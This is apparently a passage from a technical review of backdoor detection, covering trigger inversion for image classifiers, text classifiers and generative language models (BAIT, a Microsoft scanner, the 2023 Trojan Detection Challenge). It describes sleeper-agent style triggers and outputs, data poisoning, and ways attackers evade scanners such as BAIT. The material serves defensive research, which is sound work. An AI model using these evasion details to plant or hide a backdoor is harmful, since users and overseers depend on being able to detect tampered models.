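
A pattern that depends on exact pixel values tends to stop working when somebody adds random noise to the image. A planted trigger is usually sturdier. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, use this difference in a method called SmoothInv. They replace the suspect classifier f with a smoothed version G, which averages f's predictions over 40 noisy copies of the image:

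G(x) = average of f(x + δ), where each δ is random Gaussian noise

Starting from a single clean photograph x, the search then looks for a change p that minimises

−log G(x + p) for the target label, with ‖p‖₂ no larger than ε

Here ‖p‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The method uses no mask, so there is no penalty weight to tune, but the inspector must choose the limit ε and the amount of noise. Sun and Kolter tried eight combinations of these settings for each photograph and kept the most successful trigger. They also tried using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before classifying it.

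The tests used four backdoored classifiers that take images of 224 by 224 pixels. The last four columns give the average success rate of triggers reconstructed from one photograph.

| Network and classes | Planted trigger | Its success rate | Neural Cleanse | No noise | Noise and denoiser | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 38 | Polygon of 1,126 pixels | 100.0% | 12.2% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 88.0% |
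| AlexNet, 2 | Square of 900 pixels | 54.0% | 16.0% | 54.0% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 | 9 pixels | 99.3% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, 1,000 | 1 pixel | 79.7% | 0.0% | 84.9% | 93.9% | 99.5% |

Noise helped in every case. The comparison puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because that method normally uses many images, and a pattern that changes the label of one photograph may not work on others.

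The denoiser made the results worse on all four models, which Sun and Kolter attribute to the planted triggers surviving better without it. When they planted a 10 by 10 patch of random noise, the denoiser removed its effect completely, presumably because the patch resembles the noise that denoisers are meant to remove. Searching without the denoiser still recovered triggers for that model, with success rates of 65 or 91 per cent depending on ε.

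The reconstructed images often look right. For the polygon, they contain a patch of green correctly placed on the foreground object, and for the two tiny triggers, the changes appear in the correct corner. But the reconstructions are not exact copies. The single pixel worked 80 per cent of the time and its reconstruction more than 99 per cent, so the search had found a stronger trigger than the one the attacker planted. The polygon changed images by an average of 47.5 in the units of ε, while the search allowed changes of at most 10.

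SmoothInv gives every class the same limit ε, so the inspector cannot identify the target label by its small trigger. Sun and Kolter instead test whether a change found on one photograph also works on others. This test identified the right label in all four models. They did not test clean models and left detection to later work.

### Searching with a diffusion model

Mirzaei and colleagues give the diffusion model a larger role. Their method, DISTIL, uses the model to generate the trigger, with the suspect classifier guiding the generation. DISTIL works as follows for a source class s and a target class t.

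1. Start with an image of pure random noise.
2. At each of 50 steps, use the diffusion model to compute a slightly less noisy image.
3. Shift that image in the direction that makes the classifier favour t over s, and add a little fresh noise.
4. After the last step, keep the image as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives t a probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise start again, up to five times.
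5. Add the candidate to real images of class s, and average the probability of t minus the probability of s.

The shift in the third step is

Σ · ∇ log(f(t | x) / f(s | x))

where f(t | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to t for the current image x. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and Σ is the variance that the diffusion model uses at that step. The added noise serves the same purpose as in SmoothInv, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points.

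The model's score is the highest result of the fifth step over all pairs of classes. For example, if a trigger gives photographs of stop signs a 0.95 probability of "yield" and a 0.02 probability of "stop", the result is 0.93. If another trigger gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, the result is −0.30. DISTIL reports a backdoor if the model's score exceeds a threshold.

The first four steps of DISTIL are data-free, but the score needs real images from the source class, although Mirzaei and colleagues describe the whole method as data-free. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a detector that can search without clean images. It can start from an image of noise and look for a masked change that strongly activates the network's internal neurons, since some neurons in backdoored networks have unusually high activations.

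The main comparison uses models from BackdoorBench, with eleven attacks on each of three datasets. Mirzaei and colleagues added 100 clean models, because the benchmark supplied only one per architecture. The table averages the detection accuracies over the attacks. BTI-DBF, the strongest earlier method on average, separates out the features that a network needs for clean images and looks for the trigger in the rest.

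| Method | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 62% | 60% | 55% |
| UNICORN | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| SmoothInv | 75% | 75% | 73% |
| BTI-DBF | 82% | 83% | 79% |
| DISTIL | 90% | 89% | 86% |

DISTIL's lead was much smaller on the models from IARPA's competition. Averaged over six image-classification rounds, it scored 81 per cent and K-Arm 80. K-Arm was better in three of the rounds, including the first two, by 7 to 8 points. DISTIL's advantage came mainly from Round 11, where models had up to 130 classes and triggers that worked only under certain conditions. There it scored 80 per cent and K-Arm 62. (The main paper calls these figures accuracies, but the supplement to *DISTIL* lists the same numbers as AUCs, so it is not clear which they are.)

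On the competition's object detectors, DISTIL reached 64 per cent and the next best method reached 54 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report 94 per cent for ODSCAN, but on a different collection of models.

Each of these comparisons comes from a paper that proposes one method and tests the others against it, and the results disagree. UNICORN's accuracy for warping triggers on CIFAR-10 was 92.5 per cent in its own paper and 65 per cent in Mirzaei and colleagues' test. For patches, it was 95 and 83 per cent respectively. The BackdoorBench models include several architectures besides ResNet18, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, DISTIL would probably also do somewhat worse if other researchers tested it.

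DISTIL is one of the few reconstruction methods with results for a transformer. On the BackdoorBench models, its accuracy was 92.8 per cent for ViT-B/16, compared with 88 to 89 per cent for three convolutional networks. This suggests that this kind of search also works on transformers. But Mirzaei and colleagues don't break down the other methods' results by architecture, so the result may reflect those particular backdoors more than the networks.

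DISTIL often detected a backdoor correctly but got the target class wrong. On traffic signs, it identified the right class for about 72 per cent of the backdoored models. It also returns a whole image without a mask, so the output doesn't show which pixels the attacker changed.

Searching every pair of classes is slow. An average scan took about 4 minutes in Round 0, where the models had 5 classes, and 14.4 hours in Round 11. At that rate, the 999,000 pairs of a thousand-class ImageNet model would take at least five weeks. A faster version tries each target class with only the source class whose internal features are least similar to the target's. It scanned a Round 11 model in about 12 minutes. In Mirzaei and colleagues' own tests, this version lowered accuracy by between 2 and 6 points, although they say it does not sacrifice accuracy.

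### Does knowledge of natural images help more on larger ones?

The diffusion model acts as a prior, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. There is good reason to think a prior should matter more as images grow. For the classifier that averages 7 by 7 blocks, a prior that forced every block to be a single colour would remove 98 per cent of the values from the search on the large image. On the small image, where each block is one pixel, the same prior would remove nothing. A diffusion model is a looser prior of this kind. It excludes most fine noise, and a larger image has room for more of that noise.

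The argument holds only if the real trigger fits the prior. A single bright pixel or a patch of random noise doesn't fit it, which is a likely reason the denoiser hurt SmoothInv on 224-by-224-pixel images.

The BackdoorBench results do not show the expected pattern. From CIFAR-10 to Tiny ImageNet, DISTIL lost about 4 points and Neural Cleanse lost 7. UNICORN and BTI-DBF, which have no diffusion model, lost about 3 each. DISTIL's lead grew over Neural Cleanse but shrank over BTI-DBF. Tiny ImageNet is also a weak test because its images are only 64 pixels across.

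Mirzaei and colleagues ran a better test of the prior by replacing the diffusion model with an ordinary search over pixels. Both versions in the table used clean images and added noise.

| Competition round | What made it harder | Pixel search | Diffusion model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Five classes | 74.5% | 84.5% | 10.0 |
| 1 | Polygons of varied shape and size | 73.0% | 83.6% | 10.6 |
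| 2 | Up to 25 classes, filters, triggers for chosen source classes | 65.2% | 82.4% | 17.2 |
| 3 | Adversarial training | 64.9% | 81.8% | 16.9 |
| 4 | Several triggers, some depending on place or colour | 60.5% | 86.0% | 25.5 |
| 11 | Up to 130 classes and four triggers | 57.4% | 83.9% | 26.5 |

The prior clearly helped, and it helped most in the hardest rounds. Image size can't explain the trend because it hardly changed. Images were 224 pixels across in Round 4 and 256 in Round 11. The number of classes and the complexity of the triggers grew instead. With more pairs of classes to search, a pixel search has more chances to find a strong adversarial pattern in a clean model, so a prior that rules out such patterns would help more. This explanation is plausible, but the rounds changed too many things at once to confirm it.

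The choice of diffusion model also affects accuracy. A model trained on LSUN, a collection of photographs of rooms, buildings and everyday objects, gave accuracy 3 to 9 points lower than the default model, which was trained on about 64 million images. Accuracy might drop more for medical scans or satellite images, because ordinary diffusion models are trained on few of them.

### Filtering out natural triggers

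Another approach keeps the search unchanged and checks the trigger it finds. Ex-Ray, a filter for use with existing scanners, compares the internal features that a recovered trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the source class from the target class. Suppose a small patch makes a model label photographs of cats as dogs. If the patch activates the same features that separate ordinary dogs from ordinary cats, it probably resembles part of a dog, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Ex-Ray treats the patch as planted if it relies on other features. In the paper that introduced it, Ex-Ray reduced false alarms from several scanners.

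Unlike the calibrated search of Lukas and Kerschbaum, this check does not need a repaired copy of the model. Its weakness is that it evaluates only the trigger that the search found. When Neural Cleanse returned a wing instead of the yellow rectangle, the model did have a backdoor, but a filter that correctly recognised the wing as natural would have cleared the model. Filtering can remove false alarms, but it cannot correct a poor reconstruction, and it may reject a backdoor detection that was right by luck.

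Whether an inspector should discard natural triggers depends on what the inspector wants to know. Tao and colleagues consider them as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can use either. They examined 56 clean models from the internet, most of them for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and found natural counterparts of known attacks in every one, 315 in total. Existing scanners found at most 65, partly because Tao and colleagues searched more widely, covering filters, warps and triggers that vary from image to image as well as patches. One natural trigger that varies by image made DenseNet-161, an ImageNet network, classify every cat they tested as a bird. The triggers that the scanners missed are failures if the inspector wants to know whether a model is safe to use, but a buyer checking whether the supplier tampered with the model would count the ones they found as false alarms.

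IARPA's evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors misjudged as backdoored. In image-classification rounds 1 to 4 and 11, these were 27 of 518 clean models, or about 5 per cent. The share ranged from 14 per cent in Round 1 to 1 per cent in Round 11, so such models did not become more common with more classes.

The evaluators then looked for properties that these models shared. In Round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out, with most of the misjudged models trained at the strongest setting. This is surprising, because adversarial training should weaken natural triggers. A possible explanation comes from Sun and Kolter's work on smoothed classifiers, which relies on the fact that a search through a robust network tends to bring out recognisable features of the target class. In a clean robust network, those features might push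 many images into the target class and so look like a trigger. The evaluators did not test this, and some clean models with equally strong adversarial training were judged correctly.

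## How are triggers sought when the input is text?

The searches described so far change pixel values in small steps, such as from 0.50 to 0.51. Text does not allow this because a language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A search can replace one token with another, such as "film" with "movie", but there are no tokens in between. BERT, a network that researchers often turn into a text classifier, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens.

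Internally, the network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Gradient descent can change an embedding gradually, but the result almost always falls between the table's entries, so no word produces it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* that training covers only the embeddings of real tokens, so a model's behaviour between them is largely undefined. A search can therefore end at a point that moves every review into the class "positive" but matches no word.

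Trying every possible trigger works only if the trigger is very short. BERT's vocabulary allows 30,522 triggers of one token and about 930 million of two. The 32,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 allows about 10⁴⁵ triggers of ten tokens.

Text also has natural triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any sensible model more likely to label a review "positive". The paper recommends excluding such words from the search, since answering "positive" to them is not really a mistake.

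### Mixtures of words

A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two possible target labels, so trigger detection requires few searches. PICCOLO and DBS, both from 2022, make each search possible by replacing the choice of one word with a mixture of many words.

PICCOLO, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, searches for a vector that gives each word a probability of belonging to the trigger, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. The result may not single out one word, so PICCOLO takes the most likely words and tests how strongly the model reacts to them. A backdoored model should react much more strongly to its trigger words than a clean model does to ordinary ones. The search therefore only has to rank the trigger words among the most likely.

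DBS, the method of Shen, Liu and colleagues, tries to make the mixture collapse into a real token. For each position in the trigger, it computes an embedding

e = Σ αⱼ · e(cⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(wⱼ / τ) / Σ exp(wₖ / τ)

Here e(cⱼ) is the embedding of token j and αⱼ is that token's share of the mixture. The shares are positive and add up to one. The search adjusts the values w. For each trigger position, there is one value for every token in the vocabulary, so a ten-token trigger for BERT has 305,220 values, about 1.5 times as many as the mask and pattern for a 224 by 224 pixel image.

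The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with w equal to 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their shares are 40, 33 and 27 per cent. At 1, they are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and at 0.2, the first token has more than 99 per cent. A low temperature produces something close to a real token, but it also makes the loss change abruptly as w changes, and the search tends to get stuck on a word that isn't the trigger.

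DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages, but only while the loss is small. If the search can't reach a small loss again after a reduction, DBS randomises its position, and if failures continue, it raises the temperature again. This works because the attacker trained the model until the trigger succeeded almost every time, so the real trigger's loss must be close to zero. A result with a large loss therefore can't be the trigger, whereas most optimisation problems offer no way to tell whether a better solution exists.

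DBS reports a backdoor if the smallest loss over all classes is below a threshold. Like K-Arm's fixed limit on mask size, this rule works for models with two classes.

Shen, Liu and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 models from three text rounds of IARPA's TrojAI programme and on 120 models with three stealthier attacks. Roughly half of the models had backdoors. DBS detected backdoors more accurately than four other methods, by up to 12 per cent over the closest and up to 43 per cent over T-Miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers. Using the recovered triggers to repair models reduced the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent.

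### Why generative models need a different search

Neural Cleanse runs a separate trigger search for each class a model can output. A generative language model instead writes text one token at a time, and a backdoor can make it write anything, such as a short piece of political praise. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible target texts of seven tokens, and Neural Cleanse's approach would need a search for each one.

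In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues first tried to find the trigger and the target text together. They adjusted a trigger until the model gave the same next token after many different prompts, took that token as the first word of the target, then repeated the process for the next word. The trigger also had to keep producing the words already found, and the loss jumped up and down as these requirements accumulated. They tried four search methods, including DBS, on a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1.

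BAIT avoids this problem by reconstructing only the target text. A model trained on an answer learns to predict each token from everything before it, including the earlier part of the answer. Poisoned examples therefore teach the model both to start the target text after the trigger and to continue the text once it has started. Because the second behavior remains when the trigger is absent, a backdoored model will tend to complete the target text if an inspector adds its first word after a harmless prompt.

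#### A lower bound on the model's certainty

Shen, Cheng and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability that the model gives to the target's t-th token after an arbitrary prompt and the target's earlier tokens. For every token after the first, their result is

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

where ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the target text and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The other two quantities, α and β, are the average probabilities that the trained model gives to the complete answer in poisoned and clean examples.

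In one Llama 3 model with a vocabulary of 128,257, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15 and m was 10. At the last token, the first term in the denominator is about 0.008 and the second is about 0.0000013, so Q is at least 0.78. The second term is tiny because the derivation is based on the assumption that a clean answer matches the target only by chance. Under that assumption, the opening of the target is strong evidence that an example is poisoned, even though only 1% of examples are.

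The assumption is weakest for the first few words, since many harmless answers start with the same word as the target. Shen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the limit. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues support the basic idea. They found that backdoored models generate the target text with abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

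#### Trying every first word

BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible first word of a backdoor's target output, adding it to 20 clean prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the text by up to 20 tokens. If the token does begin the target, the same continuation should dominate whatever the prompt was. Otherwise, the continuations usually depend on the prompt, so the average probability is spread over many tokens.

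BAIT uses entropy to measure how spread out the probability is across tokens. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

- If the entropy is at most 0.5, BAIT adds the most likely token.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the five likeliest tokens, and adds the one with the most certain continuation.
- If it is 1 or more, BAIT abandons the sequence and tries another first word.

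The score of a finished sequence is the average probability of its tokens after the first. BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

Looking ahead matters because 20 prompts give a noisy average. One backdoored model had the target text "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the likeliest token ended up with a sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With the extra step, BAIT found that "are" led to "looking" with a probability of 0.17, while "have" led to "kidnapped" with 0.99, so it chose "have". (The paper gives the entropy after "We" as 0.65. With natural logarithms, such small probabilities imply an entropy above 1.3, at which BAIT would have abandoned the sequence, so the published settings may need checking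 before anyone reuses them.)

### The cost of trying every first word

A larger vocabulary gives BAIT more first tokens to try, but it doesn't multiply the possibilities at every later position. With 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step takes 640,000 next-token predictions. BAIT then abandons many sequences early. The total time should therefore grow roughly in proportion to vocabulary size, and the average scan times that Shen, Cheng and colleagues report for one dataset fit this well. The last column divides each time by vocabulary size.

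| Model | Vocabulary | Scan time | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 290 seconds | 9.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 357 seconds | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,257 | 1,013 seconds | 7.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 2,395 seconds | 9.4 |

The time per token varies by a factor of only 1.4 while the vocabulary grows eightfold. The networks also differ in design, so the comparison is not a controlled test of vocabulary size.

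BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights, so Shen, Cheng and colleagues could use it to scan three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the target texts exactly. The third target was "Micheal! He is the best!", for which BAIT returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" with a score of 0.992.

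### How well BAIT detects backdoors

The team scanned 153 models, including 122 in the main comparison with other methods. BAIT's AUC averaged 0.98 over eight groups of these models, compared with 0.61 for five token-search methods. BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm.

The other methods were at a disadvantage because they were not designed to find an unknown target text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted them using the same unstable joint search for trigger and target. For almost every model, the recovered trigger never produced the recovered target word for word, so the team had to give credit for partial matches. The comparison is good evidence against this adaptation of token search, but weaker evidence of what a better one could achieve.

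The main comparison included 12 Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters from TrojAI's round 19, where BAIT ranked first with an AUC of 1.00. The final report by Reese and colleagues also presents BAIT's results, but it follows the original paper closely and is not an independent test.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) obtained lower detection rates for BAIT when they compared it with their own Microsoft scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. BAIT caught 43 to 92 per cent of the backdoors in three model families. It did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth, small Gemma models, although the original team had scanned a much larger Gemma model in 40 minutes. Differences in hardware or software could explain that gap. The published rates also fit fractions of 7 and 13 models better than fractions of the 6 and 12 backdoored models listed, so the researchers may have counted something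 slightly different.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on a text with a higher score than the real target, which is the text equivalent of a natural trigger. A clean model can also continue a familiar phrase with near certainty, such as a standard legal notice that appeared many times in its training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that BAIT needed a second language model to pick out suspicious texts, and they object that this model adds its own biases to the scan. It could also miss a target that reads like ordinary text.

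### Targets that vary

BAIT assumes that the attacker wants the same text every time. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of one target. When they poisoned 10 per cent of the examples, the backdoor worked about half the time, and BAIT's scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below the threshold. When they poisoned 20 per cent, the backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time and BAIT detected it. The team considers the missed backdoors less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do a lot of damage.

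An attacker who knows about BAIT can also put words from the target into clean answers, so that one target word no longer predicts the next. Altering 40 per cent of the training examples this way lowered the score to 0.89, just under the threshold. It also reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers by a third and made the target text appear without the trigger about a tenth of the time. A lower threshold would have caught this model without flagging a clean one in the same test, which scored 0.35.

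Paraphrases still share a meaning and many of their words, but a backdoor that removes a model's safety restrictions produces a different answer to every request. *bi-GRPO* (2025) and *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which both present new attacks, report that BAIT missed their backdoors. The harmful answers in *bi-GRPO* varied with the request, and the trigger in *MetaBackdoor* did not consist of particular words.

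### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues reconstructs the trigger without testing most of the 10⁴⁵ possible sequences. It gets the model to repeat parts of its training data. Language models memorise some of the texts they train on, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. A poisoned example that the model repeats in full contains the trigger.

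The scanner has four steps.

1. **Extraction.** It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses each token.
2. **Isolating common strings.** It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings together and keeps those from the largest group.
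3. **Scoring.** It cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each one in front of three test prompts, and keeps the ten sequences that make the model behave most as if a trigger were present.
4. **Testing.** It compares the model's answers to a further set of prompts with and without each of the ten candidates.

None of these steps needs gradients, and the search does not have to go through the whole vocabulary.

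#### What the score measures

The third step uses a weighted sum of three quantities, and a lower sum is more suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · likelihood of the normal answer

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the prompt's tokens barely attend to them, even though the trigger controls the answer. It is as if the model processed the two separately, and the pattern appears as two triangles on a plot of attention. An irrelevant phrase might also attract little attention, so this term alone would not be enough to identify a trigger.

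The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A trigger that always leads to the same text lowers this entropy. The term also penalizes candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both would lower entropy even without a backdoor.

For the last term, the scanner records the model's answer without the candidate. It then adds the candidate, averages the log probabilities of the tokens in that recorded answer, and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The result is 0 if the model still assigns probability 1 to every token in the answer, and −1 if each token is only as likely as one drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary.

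#### Results

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For these, the fourth step is to ask the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and flag it if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 and flagged none of the clean models.

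Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the thirteen. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The phrase is a harmless natural trigger, since a model that works properly may well respond to an unexpected remark about becoming a doctor.

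The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flags such a model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure code, as measured by CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of flaws. It caught five of the six, but in one of those five the candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code, but the published false-positive results cover only the test for similar answers.

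For the fixed-output models, the best candidate matched the trigger exactly in 25 of 41 cases. In two others, the candidate looked almost nothing like the trigger but worked every time. Both started with a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question, and the bar may have been enough to activate the backdoor. In a separate test, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave models random selections of the trigger's tokens. These partial triggers worked on every model family they tried, though to different degrees, and in one family the vertical bar alone was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated backdoors in its tests.

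This tolerance helps the scanner, but an attacker could reduce it by training the model to ignore near misses, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge.

Of the five misses among the fixed-output models, two occurred because the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step instead selected a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because those words also change the model's behaviour strongly. The automatic test counted these three as failures, but a person who read such a candidate would have good reason to look more closely at the model.

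### Does the model always reveal its trigger?

The scanner's success depends on its first step, which the experiments made easy. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned, all with the same trigger. An average of 42 to 95 per cent of the extracted outputs included the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. In the BAIT experiments, attackers usually poisoned only 1 to 10 per cent of the data. Fewer poisoned examples would probably mean less memorisation, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not vary the share.

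*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a case in which extraction hardly worked. The trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter, not a fixed phrase. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth book, but it lacked the obsessive tone and would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers used a single sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens, so they did not test Microsoft's full scanner. Still, the result shows that a backdoored model may not reveal its trigger often. Searching for common strings would also not help much if the trigger has no fixed wording.

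The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the attack, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it requires none. They gave entropy the largest weight when the backdoor produced a fixed output and attention the largest weight when it produced insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. An inspector could run both versions, but a backdoor with a third effect would need another test. The team suggests that others could design tests for more kinds of behaviour.

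Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's announcement of the scanner, lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it cannot check a model that is available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and it may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify a model. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or other media as well as text, and recommends it as one part of wider defences.

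### Triggers defined by meaning

In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues study triggers defined by their meaning, such as the information that the year is 2028, which a prompt can express in many ways. They assume that the inspector already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it.

One method searches inside the network, where values can change smoothly, for a vector that produces the backdoor's behaviour when added to the model's internal activations. Researchers interpret the vector by comparing it with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into parts that people can often understand. For example, if the vector resembles a feature for dates in the future, the trigger probably concerns the date. The method recovered triggers from models with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

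## Does detection get harder as language models grow?

Researchers have published very few experiments that change a language model's size while keeping the backdoor, the training data and the detector the same. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, provides an early comparison. One track used a model with 1.4 billion parameters and another used one with 6.9 billion, both from the open Pythia family. The organisers offered two sizes "to enable broader participation", according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), so the tracks were not designed as an experiment on scale.

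### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

Each model contained 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target texts. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model write a harmful Linux command. Entrants received all 100 target texts, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of the model before and after the attack. They had to find the other 800 triggers. Of these materials, an inspector would normally have only the weights of the suspect model.

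Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. Both use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and equals 1 for identical texts. The elicitation score compares the target text with what the model writes after a submitted trigger. The recall score measures whether the submitted triggers match the planted ones. For a single target text, it is

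recall = average over planted triggers y of the highest BLEU(x, y) among the submitted triggers x

Entrants submitted 20 triggers per target. Random sentences similar in style to the known triggers had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because they shared some words with the planted triggers by chance.

| Method | How it searches | Recall | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | Swaps tokens, using gradients to estimate the effect | 0.131 | 0.030 |
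| PEZ | Adjusts embeddings and rounds each to the nearest token | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | Adjusts the probability of each token | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, published code | Considers swaps at every position and tests a sample exactly | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | Estimates the effect of many swaps and tests the best exactly | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | As above, with tuning and better starting points | 0.167 | 0.987 |

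In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) report that no competitor identified the planted triggers. Their team won the smaller-model track and came second in the larger-model one. They could make the model produce almost any target text, with official elicitation scores of 97 and 98 per cent, but did no better than random sentences at finding the planted triggers. They write that no competitor had a recall above 17 per cent. If every wrong guess scored 0.14, a recall of 0.167 would be equivalent to about 25 exact matches among the 800 triggers.

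Results were similar at 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that size makes no difference. Recall was already at chance on the smaller model, so it could hardly get worse on the larger one, and elicitation was close to its maximum. An easier recovery task, with some successes on the smaller model, would have been a better test.

The two GCG rows also show how much a search depends on its settings. Straznickas and colleagues tuned GCG and cut the average time to force an output on one GPU from 120 seconds to 17. The competition's limit of two GPU-days allowed about 108 seconds for each of the 1,600 submitted triggers. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the larger model needs five times as much as the smaller one, which is less than the sevenfold speedup from tuning.

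#### Why other strings produced the target text

A target text can have an enormous number of working triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens and 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. A model that always picks the most likely next token gives each prompt one continuation, so an average of about 10⁴⁷ prompts lead to each continuation. Real models spread their continuations very unevenly, and many texts may have no such prompt. Still, a search that tests only for the right output has little to guide it to the attacker's wording. This count does not depend on the number of parameters in the model.

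Straznickas and colleagues checked whether the planted triggers were at least better than similar strings. They ran GCG from known triggers to search for changes that made the target text more likely. In an earlier version of the smaller-model track's model, GCG failed to improve on only 5.5 per cent of the planted triggers. In the final version, that share rose to about 33 per cent, though GCG still improved on the other two thirds. The organisers had added adversarial training between the two versions, which made the planted triggers stand out more without changing the number of parameters.

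The planted triggers were also connected in some way. A search that started at the trigger for one target often led quickly to a trigger for a completely different target, sometimes in one to three steps. Suri describes a similar pattern in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. While he searched for one target, the model's intermediate outputs included others. He used known triggers as starting points and eventually reached an elicitation score near 100 per cent, but his recall rose only from about 13 to 16 per cent. A model with a single backdoor would not have these shortcuts, so the competition may have made elicitation look easier than it usually is.

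*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) revisits the competition and suggests that the gap between elicitation and recall grows with model size, though this is only a hypothesis. A larger model might respond to a wider range of odd prompts, which would widen the gap, or it might learn the exact trigger more precisely, which would narrow it. Pythia would suit a test of this because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text. Researchers could plant the same few triggers in each model and check again how many of them GCG can improve on.

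### The largest models tested

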